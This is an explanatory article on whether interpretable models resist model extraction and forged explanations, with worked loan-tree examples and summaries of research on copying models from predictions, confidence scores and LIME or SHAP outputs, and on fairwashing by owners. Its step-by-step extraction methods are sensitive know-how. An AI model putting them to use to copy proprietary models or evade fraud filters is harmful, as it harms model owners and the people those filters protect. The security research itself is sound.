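# Are interpretable models more secure against copying and forged explanations?

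## Which attacks are at issue, and who carries them out?

An interpretable model, also called a readable model, is a predictive model whose complete decision logic a person can read and follow. Examples include short decision trees, lists of if-then rules and the scorecards on which doctors add up points. Lenders, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help decide on loans, bail and treatment, and the people affected often cannot see how the model works. That leaves room for two kinds of abuse. An outsider can build a copy of the model by sending it inputs and studying the answers, and the owner can give people false reasons for the model's decisions. Whether a readable model resists abuse better than an opaque model with explanations added on top may depend on which of the two is involved.

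### Readable models and black boxes

No single test determines whether a model is readable. A simple form is not enough, because nobody can grasp a linear model with a thousand weights. For tabular data, size is a fair guide to readability, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

A black box, the opposite of an interpretable model, can be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that is merely proprietary (Rudin 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Deep neural networks are usually the first kind, and they stay complicated even if their owners publish them. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is the second kind. Rudin writes that, going by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it.

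Rudin compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with a model simple enough to read in full. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models have similar rates of correct and false predictions.

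A smaller invented example will do for most purposes. Suppose a bank lends by this tree:

- Income below 5,000: deny.
- Income of 5,000 or more, aged 25 or over: approve.
- Income of 5,000 or more, under 25: approve if savings are at least 5,000, otherwise deny.

The bank refuses a 22-year-old applicant who earns 8,000 and has saved 3,000. The tree shows that the refusal is because the applicant is under 25 and has savings below 5,000, even though the income is sufficient. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it states reasoning the model used for the decision. A faithful explanation can leave things out, and this one does not tell the applicant what happens to people who earn less than 5,000.

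### How explanations get added to a black box

Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model needs a substitute. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that approximates or summarises the model after the decision. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number representing its influence on one decision.

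LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the black box near a single case. It generates many variations of the input, runs each through the black box, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. In the 22-year-old's case, the black box approves variations with more savings or a few more years of age, so savings and age receive sizeable weights. LIME requires only local fidelity, meaning that the linear model agrees with the black box near the one case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

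SHAP's calculation comes from cooperative game theory. It starts from a baseline prediction, introduces the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. The baseline normally comes from a reference population, but this example uses a single approved customer aged 40, with an income of 9,000 and savings of 10,000. The loan is still approved if only the customer's age is replaced with the applicant's, or only the savings with the applicant's lower savings. It is denied only when both are replaced, so whichever is replaced second accounts for the whole change. Each comes second in half the orders, so with approval as 1 and denial as 0, age and savings each get −½ and income gets 0. These values add up to the change in the prediction, as Lundberg and Lee require, but they don't include the thresholds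 of 25 and 5,000.

In practice, SHAP often estimates these values much as LIME does, by sampling variations and fitting a linear model. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in security work, that the two methods differ in how they weight the variations. LIME weights a variation by its closeness to the original, while SHAP uses the weight that the corresponding group of features would carry in the game-theoretic formula.

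A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that would have received the other decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They find such inputs with a search that balances getting the desired answer from the model against keeping the new input as close as possible to the original.

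Which counterfactual is closest depends on how changes are measured. In the loan tree, the 22-year-old would have got the loan with savings of 5,000, and would also have got it at 25. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that the feature typically varies. If ages typically vary by ten years and savings by 4,000, three more years counts as 0.3 and another 2,000 in savings counts as 0.5, so the search returns the age. A different measure could return the savings. Both statements are true, but a bank that would rather not discuss age would prefer the one about savings. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that deliberately exploits this. It favours one demographic group but tells a rejected applicant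 that a doubled income would have secured the loan.

### Fidelity, and the supply of good models

Copying and false explanation both make use of surrogates, which are models built to imitate another model. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same answer. For a surrogate *c*, an original *b* and a set of inputs *X*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write it as

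$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x)=b(x)\big),$$

where the indicator 𝕀 counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement.

Measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of *X*. If 5 in 100 of the bank's applicants are under 25, earn enough and have the savings, a copy of the loan tree that refuses everyone under 25 still agrees with the original on 95% of real applicants, despite missing a whole branch. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, therefore measure agreement twice, once on data that resemble the training data and once on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts.

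High fidelity also differs from high accuracy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a high-fidelity copy repeats the original's mistakes. An attacker who wants accuracy would rather correct them. A high-fidelity copy also may not explain the original faithfully, because two models can agree on nearly every case for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS could use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, without using race itself.

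How often can an owner find a readable model that predicts well enough? The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name Rashomon effect to the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set collects them. In the notation of *Can we Agree?* (2023), for a class of models *F*, an error measure *L*, the best model *f\** and a tolerance ε,

$$R = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}.$$

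If the best tree misclassifies 28% of loans and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every tree that misclassifies at most 29%.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a large set of about equally accurate models is likely to include readable ones. The argument depends on noise in the data. Nobody can predict exactly who will repay a loan, so many models perform about equally well, and since simple functions can approximate complicated ones, some of those models will be simple. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports a single decision tree with about 72% accuracy, comparable to the best deep learning and boosted-tree models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) relays a simple way to guess whether a dataset has a large set of good models: train several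 very different kinds of model, and if they perform about the same, the set is probably large. The argument is much weaker for images, where complex networks do perform better. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to produce ties between models.

Lenders and others making similar decisions, then, often have a real choice between a readable model and a complex one. But *Can we Agree?* notes that the many near-optimal models may rely on different features, so a bank may have access to a second model that is nearly as accurate as the one it runs and looks better to a regulator.

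### Two attackers and their victims

The first threat is model extraction, in which an outsider copies a hidden model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. The victim is the model's owner. Tramèr and colleagues assume an attacker who starts without the model's parameters or training data, and they list three motives. The first is to avoid paying for predictions. In 2016 Google let model owners charge other users a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, while predictions from a copy are free. The second is to learn about the training data, since some attacks that recover information about individual records work better when the attacker has the model. The third is evasion, because anyone who has a copy of a fraud or spam filter can use it to practice getting past the original.

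A lender has versions of all these worries. A rival could use a copy of its model without paying for the loan histories behind it, and an applicant could work out which figure on the form to misstate. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) complain that research on explanations has concentrated on protecting the people a model scores and has overlooked the companies that build it. They argue that lenders will not adopt a model that competitors can easily reverse-engineer.

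In the second threat, the owner is the attacker. The owner forges an explanation to hide the real reasons for a decision from the person judged and anyone who audits on that person's behalf. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the owner to a bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin but gives them a different reason. They say the real reason may be illegal, or the owner may have a business interest in hiding it, whether to protect a secret, avoid bad press or stop customers from gaming the system.

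The rejected guest can check only that the stated reason applies to them and is consistent with the refusal. They can't see whether the bouncer applies the same rule to everyone else. Likewise, the 22-year-old whom the bank refuses for "savings below 5,000" can confirm that their savings are below that amount, but can't see that a 40-year-old with the same savings and income would have got the loan.

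Forgery can also target the model as a whole. Aïvodji and colleagues use the term fairwashing for a company falsely making its models appear fair. In their scenario, a company that fears an audit builds a readable surrogate of its unfair model and shows the auditor the surrogate instead. It chooses a surrogate that agrees with the original on most cases but looks fairer. Explaining or submitting one model while another makes the decisions is called model swapping. A thief who wants a model to use and a forger who wants one that people will believe are therefore looking for much the same thing, a high-fidelity surrogate.

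Post-hoc explanations are not suspect in every setting. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient want different things. They conclude that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial settings. Their standard example is a refused loan, where the bank usually supplies the explanation itself and knows that the applicant may use it to contest the decision.

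Copiers target a model's owner, whereas forged explanations come from the owner, so a defence against one attack can help the other. Publishing the loan tree lets every applicant recompute the decision, but it also gives a copier the whole model. Keeping the tree secret makes copying harder but prevents applicants from checking the decision. A cap on the number of queries slows down both copiers and auditors, since according to Le Merrer and Trédan an auditor can expose a lying service only by asking repeatedly and looking for contradictions. Vague explanations reveal less to rivals but make it easier for the owner to mislead.

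### Four forms of access

What either attacker can do depends heavily on what the service discloses, which the term "black box" describes poorly. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) find the term applied both to services that return only a decision and to services that return the model's full gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. Both kinds of service hide the parameters, but the second discloses far more. They recommend asking separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service discloses.

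There are four common arrangements. In the first, the owner publishes the model. In the second, the owner hides the model but provides an explanation with each decision. In the third, the owner hides the model and returns only predictions. In the fourth, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that binds the owner to one model without revealing it. The owner can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision, which shows that the committed model produced it and reveals nothing else about the model.

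| Arrangement | What the 22-year-old receives | Position of a copier | Position of a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The whole tree | Has the model already | Must secretly run a different model |
| Hidden, with explanations | "Denied", with a reason | Gains a decision and a clue from each query | Can give a false reason |
| Hidden, predictions only | "Denied" | Must infer the rules from the answers | Has no reasons to forge until somebody demands them |
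| Hidden, with a commitment | "Denied", with a proof | Gains whatever the decisions and any explanations reveal | Cannot change models unnoticed where proofs accompany decisions |

The rows are less distinct in practice. An owner can use a commitment with or without explanations, and a commitment binds the bank to one model without making that model fair. People can also have different access to the same model. A supervisor might inspect the source code and training data while applicants see a single sentence. Even if a service returns only predictions, an outsider with enough queries can generate explanations with LIME, which needs only the model's answers.

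### Where opinion divides

One common answer is that readable models are safer because they have no separate explanation to falsify. When a black box is explained by a post-hoc method, a dishonest owner can make the explanation differ from what the model computes. Rudin argued in 2018 that a tree provides its own explanation, faithful to what it computes, as part of a wider case for publishing models in high-stakes decisions. Bordt and colleagues also expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had examined such models in an adversarial setting.

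The contrary answer is that readable models reveal their logic to anyone who wants to copy them. A LIME or SHAP explanation names features that mattered, whereas a true rule gives the model's decision for an entire region of the input space. An attacker who learns that the bank refuses every income below 5,000 no longer needs to query the model about applicants who earn less. Zhong and colleagues conclude that explanations from readable models are far more valuable to an attacker, and they propose a method, Faithful Defense, for giving true reasons that disclose less. The first two answers concern different attackers, and they hardly come from rival camps, since Rudin is one of the paper's three authors.

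A third group focuses on access and proof more than on the kind of model. Oksuz and colleagues find no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works; the risk depends on which signal leaks, how the attacker obtains it and what the attacker already knows. Le Merrer and Trédan doubt that anyone can currently trust a remote explanation, and they call for protocols that would make explanations provable, perhaps by cryptographic means. This view is probably closest to the truth, but the kind of model still matters somewhat, because a large neural network may lack the short, exact reason for each decision that the loan tree's owner can state, prove or leak.

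## How easily can a readable model be copied from its predictions alone?

Predictions alone are often enough to copy a small readable model, even though they provide very little information. The number of queries needed depends mostly on whether the service returns a confidence score with each decision and on how complex the model is.

### Solving for the weights

Many credit scores are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each of an applicant's *d* features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and turns the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees the probability can undo the last step and get the total back:

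$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

The copier chose the features *x*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and β. Each query gives one linear equation, so Tramèr and colleagues point out that *d*+1 queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns, provided that no equation can be derived from the others.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income, age and savings. A copier submits an application with zeros everywhere and gets a probability of 0.119. This corresponds to a total of −2, so β is −2. An application with an income of 1 (in thousands) and zeros elsewhere returns 0.182, which makes the total −1.5 and the weight on income 0.5. Two more queries give the weights on age and savings. None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the copier can send all four in one batch.

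On the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the model was trained on, so the copier still needs four queries even if a bank paid for a million loan histories to train the model.

### Tracing the branches of a tree

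A decision tree has no weights to solve for, so Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence scores that BigML, a company selling predictions online, returned with each prediction. BigML calculated the score separately for each leaf, the end point of a branch. If no two leaves have the same score, the copier can tell from the score which leaf an input has reached.

Say the four leaves of the loan tree have these scores: 0.91 for refusals on low income, 0.84 for approvals at 25 or over, 0.72 for approvals of younger people with savings, and 0.66 for refusals of younger people without them. The copier starts with the 22-year-old who earns 8,000 and has saved 3,000, and sees "denied, 0.66". They then change one feature at a time:

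1. With income at its lowest value, the score changes to 0.91. The tree must split on income somewhere in between, and repeated halving of the range finds the split at 5,000.
2. With age at its highest value, the answer changes to "approved, 0.84", and halving finds the split at 25.
3. With savings at their highest value, the answer changes to "approved, 0.72", and halving finds the split at 5,000.

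The copier now knows exactly which applicants reach the 0.66 leaf, and has an example from each of the other three leaves. They repeat the procedure from those examples until they find no new leaves.

The scores help because each leaf covers a single continuous range of values for each feature. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who are otherwise identical reach the same leaf, so does every otherwise identical person between those ages, and the copier can skip them. Without scores, the copier can't safely do this, because two refusals could come from different leaves with an approval in between.

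BigML also answered queries with features left blank. It followed the tree until it reached a test of a missing feature, then returned the score at that point. A copier could therefore submit an empty application, fill in one feature at a time to see which one the tree tested first, and work down from the top.

Tramèr and colleagues ran both versions in 2016 against models they had set up in their own accounts. They exactly recovered a 26-leaf BigML tree that classified loan risk, using 1,722 queries with every input filled in, or 1,150 when they could leave some blank. Recovering logistic regression models on Amazon took between 278 and 1,485 queries, including those used to work out how Amazon preprocessed the inputs. The most expensive of these attacks cost $0.15. The services have changed since then, but the math behind the attacks still holds.

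The tree attack is weaker when different leaves return the same decision and score. Another BigML tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of decision and score. When the attack used only complete queries, its copy matched the tree on 92% of test data and 86% of uniformly drawn inputs. When queries could leave some values blank, the copy matched on every input tested.

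### When the service returns only a decision

An obvious defense is to stop returning scores. Amazon gave its scores to 16 significant digits, which can carry about 53 bits, whereas a yes-or-no decision carries at most one. A milder option is to round the scores. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rounding to three or four decimal places made the attack much less effective on most classification trees, but regressions with several classes were still much easier to copy from scores rounded to two places than from decisions alone.

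In 2005, before any of these services existed, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a method for copying a linear model that sorts inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter, from its decisions alone. The method looks for inputs on the boundary between the two decisions, where the weighted total is almost exactly zero. Each such input again gives an equation in the unknown weights, but finding it takes a search. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the method on their logistic regressions, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. They also trained a copy on a few answers, queried the inputs it was least certain about, and retrained it. This approach took 827 queries on average to reach 99% agreement.

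Active learning means choosing the most informative examples to label. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, show that any active-learning method that can make up its own examples can also extract a model with the same number of queries, so copiers can draw on decades of work on efficient learning. For a linear model with *d* features, they cite a method that gets within a distance ε of the true weights in roughly 2*d* log(1/ε) queries. At Amazon's prices, they could copy most linear models for about $0.09, using decisions alone. They also copied decision trees from decisions alone, which Tramèr and colleagues had not tried, and did so about as efficiently as the earlier attacks that used scores.

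The loan tree is small enough to copy by hand. Suppose income and savings each take 1,000 possible values, from 0 to 9,990 in steps of 10, and age runs from 18 to 97. The copier first submits the eight applications that combine the lowest or highest value of each feature. The bank approves three of them, all with the high income. Among the eight are pairs of applicants who differ in one feature and get opposite decisions:

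| Threshold sought | Same for both applicants | Refused | Approved | Possible values | Further queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Aged 97, savings 9,990 | Income 0 | Income 9,990 | 1,000 | About 10 |
| Age | Income 9,990, savings 0 | Aged 18 | Aged 97 | 80 | About 7 |
| Savings | Income 9,990, aged 18 | Savings 0 | Savings 9,990 | 1,000 | About 10 |

For each pair, the copier submits an applicant halfway between the two. If the bank approves, the threshold is at or below the halfway value; if it refuses, the threshold is above. Each answer rules out half of the possible values, so ten queries are enough for 1,000 values (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and seven are enough for 80 (2⁷ = 128). Copying the whole tree takes about 35 queries. With random applications, the copier would need around 1,000 queries to locate a single threshold to the same precision.

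The copier has assumed that each feature has only one threshold, and can check this by comparing the copy's decisions with the bank's on random applications. If the two disagree on at least 1% of possible applications, 300 random ones will reveal a disagreement about 95% of the time. A bank can make even 35 made-up applications hard to submit by limiting queries or looking for suspicious ones. Explanations may reduce the number of applications needed, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) report in *AUTOLYCUS*, although Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, copy similar models well without them.

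### Why small models need few queries

The bank has little information to hide. Once the copier knows the shape of the loan tree, there are about 80 million ways (1,000 × 80 × 1,000) to set its three thresholds. Twenty-six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^26, or about 67 million, possibilities, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 27 queries, the number that the three searches take. The minimum number of queries grows with the length of the model's description, and a model that a person can read in full has a short description.

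A short description does not guarantee that a copier can get near this minimum. This is possible for linear models, because the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights, but trees are less predictable. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) consider trees in which every leaf gives a different answer, much as in the attack on BigML. They prove that, for a fixed number of leaves, the queries needed to classify *n* inputs with *d* features grow in proportion to *d* + log *n*. Adding a feature or doubling the number of inputs therefore adds only a fixed number of queries. Their general method has a factor that could grow exponentially with the number of leaves, but for a chain of if-then rules, such as the loan tree, the factor grows only with the square of that number.

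The guarantee no longer holds when many leaves share two answers. Black and colleagues note that a tree with only two possible decisions can require a number of queries proportional to *n*, which amounts to trying every input. Suppose the bank adds an exception to the loan tree and approves a 43-year-old with an income of exactly 3,170 and savings of exactly 620. Everyone else with a low income is still refused, and the copier can't use those refusals to locate the exception. The copier has to find one application among 80 million by chance. Confidence scores could reveal the exception, because the tree needs several extra splits to isolate it and each split creates a leaf with its own score.

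This matters mainly to someone who wants a perfect copy. Exact learning, as *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) defines it, requires a copy logically equivalent to the original. Most thieves would accept a copy that is wrong about one applicant in 80 million. If a small share of errors is acceptable, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to an algorithm by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour for trees with yes-or-no features. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and the precision required, so it does not grow exponentially with any of them.

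The copier also benefits from guessing what kind of model the bank uses. Tramèr and colleagues copied a regression with 530 parameters almost perfectly using 530 queries. A neural network with 111,005 parameters, which they trained to imitate the same regression, reached only 99.5% agreement after 5,300 queries. But an owner cannot rely on keeping the type of model secret, because a copier can collect one set of answers, fit several kinds of model to them and keep whichever fits best.

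An attacker who can observe a tree's computation needs even fewer queries to copy it. Tramèr and colleagues' method for complete queries searches every feature again at each leaf, so in the worst case the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attacker who can also detect which branches the tree takes while it runs on supposedly protected hardware. That attacker searches once per split. For a tree with four leaves, three features and ten halvings per search, the formulas give about 480 queries without the branch information and 52 with it, ignoring constant factors.

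### What a neural network costs to copy

Small neural networks are not much safer than regressions if the service returns probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues copied networks with a single layer of 20 hidden neurons to over 99.9% agreement, using 5,410 queries on average. They couldn't solve the equations directly, so they trained a copy to fit the returned probabilities. When they used only the networks' decisions, 108,200 queries per network gave 99.2% agreement on test data.

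Recovering the parameters of a deeper network is a different kind of problem, which cryptographers have studied. In the networks they usually attack, each neuron outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. The network's output therefore bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these bends can work out the first layer's weights, use them to calculate what the second layer receives, and continue layer by layer. Errors build up from one layer to the next, and neurons that rarely switch produce few bends to find.

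In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) attacked networks with eight hidden layers using the raw numerical outputs. They report that earlier methods could not efficiently get past the third hidden layer. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered trained networks from decisions alone by following the boundary between two decisions and looking for bends in it. Both teams used small networks trained to classify images.

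| Hidden layers | Service returns | Queries | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 8 neurons | Raw outputs | About 300 million and 930 million (two networks) | No missing weight matters on 73–75% of inputs | Liu and colleagues |
| 4 layers of 16 neurons | Decision only | About 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% agreement (two networks) | Ito and colleagues |
| 6 layers of 16 neurons | Decision only | About 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% agreement (two networks) | Ito and colleagues |

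At Google's 2016 minimum price, the loan tree would cost less than two cents to copy and the four-layer network about $2.7 million. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as inputs, and that the service calculates with high precision. They measured how well the copy agreed with the original on random noise, which gives little evidence of how well the two would agree on pictures.

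The number of parameters does not explain how much work these attacks take. The easier of Liu and colleagues' two networks to copy has only about 6,800 parameters, yet they mention a 2020 attack that recovered a shallow network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries. Depth seems to be the greater obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), an earlier paper by Ito's team, showed that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack that uses only the model's decisions, and that finding inputs where such a neuron switches gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper. The paper also offers a way around some of these neurons, and the team's 2026 attack adapts it for other weights that are hard to reach.

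Most larger networks still cannot be recovered exactly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends decision-based recovery to a small image-recognition network, but some of its results for a larger network rely on access to that network's internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had access to the internal signals and even the weights of two networks that sort pictures into ten categories, but their reconstructions agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of pictures.

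Biswas and colleagues also explain why high agreement does not prove that someone has recovered the parameters. In these networks, doubling a neuron's constant and all its incoming weights, then halving its outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. "Exact" recovery therefore means recovery up to changes of this sort, which is enough for a thief who only wants to use the model.

In these results, deep networks take far more effort to copy than readable models, but the methods are improving quickly. Nobody had demonstrated the full attack from decisions alone on a trained deep network before 2026. An owner who relies on complexity for protection is assuming that the next improvement won't work on their model.

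### Copying a model or matching its accuracy

A rival lender may not need to copy the bank's model, because its own model can be just as accurate even if the two often disagree. Suppose each model misclassifies 28% of loans. The two agree on every applicant if they misclassify the same loans, but if their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 56% of applicants, which is a fidelity of only 44%.

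If a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, as seems to be common for credit data, a rival with its own loan histories can train an equivalent without querying the bank's model. Query limits can't prevent that, and neither can a more complex model. Replacing the bank's tree with a deep network would make its exact decisions much harder to reproduce, but the rival would have no commercial reason to reproduce them. Secrecy protects more when the rival lacks data, because copying the model would save it from having to buy loan histories. It also protects more in tasks such as image recognition, where a simple model isn't an adequate substitute.

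People who want to get past a model rarely need to know all of its decisions. For example, a 22-year-old with a sufficient income who wants to know how much savings to claim needs to find only one threshold, which takes about ten queries. An imperfect copy can also be enough to attack a complex model. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Nicolas Papernot and others in which copies of neural networks agreed with the originals only about 80% of the time, but could still be used to design inputs that had a high probability of fooling the originals.

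When a service returns only predictions, then, a readable model is usually easier to copy exactly than a complex one, and the difference can be enormous. It matters most to an owner whose complex model predicts better than a readable one would, and whose rivals can't get the data to train their own.

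## Do feature-importance explanations make copying easier?

Some services explain each decision, often with a feature attribution from LIME or SHAP. Reviews generally conclude that these explanations help copiers. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that attacks using explanations need fewer queries than attacks using predictions alone, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that explanations can make extraction significantly more effective. However, experiments from 2026 suggest that, for small models of tabular data, attributions add little on average and much of the improvement came from choosing queries well.

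### How Autolycus chooses its queries

Autolycus, which Oksuz and colleagues published in its final form in 2024, copies hidden models of fairly simple kinds. It works on decision trees and logistic regressions, on naive Bayes models, which treat each feature as a separate piece of evidence for a class, and on nearest-neighbour models, which decide a case by looking at the most similar past cases. The copier needs a few realistic inputs to start from. The usual settings are one input per class with LIME and five per class with SHAP. The copier then repeats three steps:

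1. Submit an input and record the decision and the explanation.
2. Pick the three features with the largest attributions.
3. Create new inputs that each change one of those features, up or down, and add them to the queue.

When the query budget runs out, or there are enough examples of every class, the copier trains a model of the same kind on the answers. The copier uses the explanation only to help choose the next query.

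A SHAP value measures how much a feature mattered but doesn't show which value to try instead, so the copier changes the feature by an amount based on how widely it varies. LIME's standard version for tabular data is more helpful because it divides each numeric feature into bins and attaches its weights to the bins. The explanation then refers to "savings between 1,000 and 4,000" instead of just "savings", so the copier can try values just outside that range.

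Suppose the bank's LIME software divides savings at 1,000, 4,000 and 7,000, and age at 30, 42 and 57. The copier starts with the 22-year-old who earns 8,000 and has saved 3,000. Raising savings to 4,010 gets another refusal, with an explanation that puts savings in the 4,000 to 7,000 bin. The copier then tries 7,010 and gets an approval. For age, the first jump, from 22 to 31, is enough. Raising savings by 10 at a time would have taken 200 queries to reach the savings threshold.

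These explanations don't include the real thresholds, 25 and 5,000. A tree trained on the answers would probably put the savings threshold at 5,510, halfway between the last refusal and the first approval. Autolycus therefore produces an approximate copy, while the halving search described earlier finds the whole loan tree exactly in about 35 queries.

Oksuz and colleagues report that the Autolycus attack copied a logistic regression for breast cancer data with high similarity in 100 queries. In a later review, they acknowledge that the attack needs larger and more varied starting data to copy complex trees, and that pixel-level explanations were not informative enough to copy the image models they tried.

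Magara and colleagues reran the attack with LIME on 30 models, allowing 100 queries for the breast cancer data and 1,000 for each of five other datasets. The copies agreed with the originals on an average of 76% of test cases. Agreement ranged from 43%, for a tree that recognises handwritten digits, to 98%, for a logistic regression on nursery-school applications. Magara and colleagues report the average score across copies. The scores from the original study are more favourable because Oksuz and colleagues trained several copies each time and reported the one closest to the target, judged on the same data they used for the final score.

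Oksuz and colleagues found that Autolycus needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks, but they took the earlier attacks' figures from other papers. They also did not run Autolycus without the explanations, so their results show that the whole procedure works but not how much the explanations contributed.

In the rerun, 100 queries produced a copy of the breast cancer regression that agreed with the original only 63% of the time. Autolycus uses only the decisions and the explanations, but the service in that experiment also returned probabilities. The data have 30 features and two classes, so a copier who used exact probabilities in an equation-solving attack, as Tramèr and colleagues did, could have solved for every weight with 31 queries. If an owner returns precise probabilities, they make copying easier than the LIME explanations do.

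### Testing the ranking and the bin edges separately

Magara and colleagues split the explanation into a ranking of the features, which both LIME and SHAP provide, and the bin edges, which only LIME provides. They tested each part on six datasets and five kinds of model. The fifth kind was the random forest, which combines the votes of many trees and is much harder to read than a single tree. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and model, they split the data ten ways and trained a new target model for each split.

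One test of the ranking replaced the three top-ranked features with three chosen at random and left the rest of Autolycus unchanged. Fidelity averaged 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random features (95% interval for the difference, −1.77 to +1.35). With LIME's ranking it was 0.64 points lower, and that interval also included zero.

These averages hide large differences between models. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, the SHAP ranking improved the copy of a decision tree by 9.8 points but made the copy of a logistic regression 11.2 points worse. Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which models a ranking would make easier to copy.

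A ranking could mislead a copier because it describes what mattered for one applicant, and the copier needs to know what matters for all of them. In the loan tree, for example, the earlier SHAP calculation for the 22-year-old gave weight only to age and savings. A copier who started from this applicant and varied only those two features would never lower the income, and so would not discover that the bank refuses everyone who earns less than 5,000. A copier who picked features at random would sometimes vary income.

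The bin edges did help. Both versions of the attack changed the same top-ranked features by the same small step, but one started from the edge of the LIME bin and the other from the feature's current value. Starting from the edge added 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. The gains were largest, at 15 to 41 points, on a dataset that matches soil and weather readings to 17 crops.

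Part of that gain probably comes from longer jumps. The version without bin edges moves one unit at a time, so it explores poorly when a feature ranges over hundreds of units. In a few cases, using the edges made the results worse, including a 10-point loss on the breast cancer regression. Magara and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences on that dataset, since it has only 85 test cases and a single disagreement changes the result by more than a point.

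### Why the bin edges reveal nothing about the model

By default, LIME places the edges at the quartiles of its background data, the three values that divide the sorted data into four equal groups. The background data is usually the training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) sets out the full procedure, which computes the edges before querying the model. If the bank replaced its loan tree with a completely different model but the applicants stayed the same, the edges would stay at 1,000, 4,000 and 7,000.

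Anyone with data on similar applicants can therefore estimate the edges by sorting each column and reading off the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way down. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that quartiles computed from 500 examples were very close to the true ones.

Magara and colleagues checked whether such estimates were good enough for an attack. For the 12 combinations where the bin edges had clearly helped, they compared the service's edges with edges that the copier had computed from separate data. The service's edges did 0.71 points worse on average and never did more than 1.1 points better.

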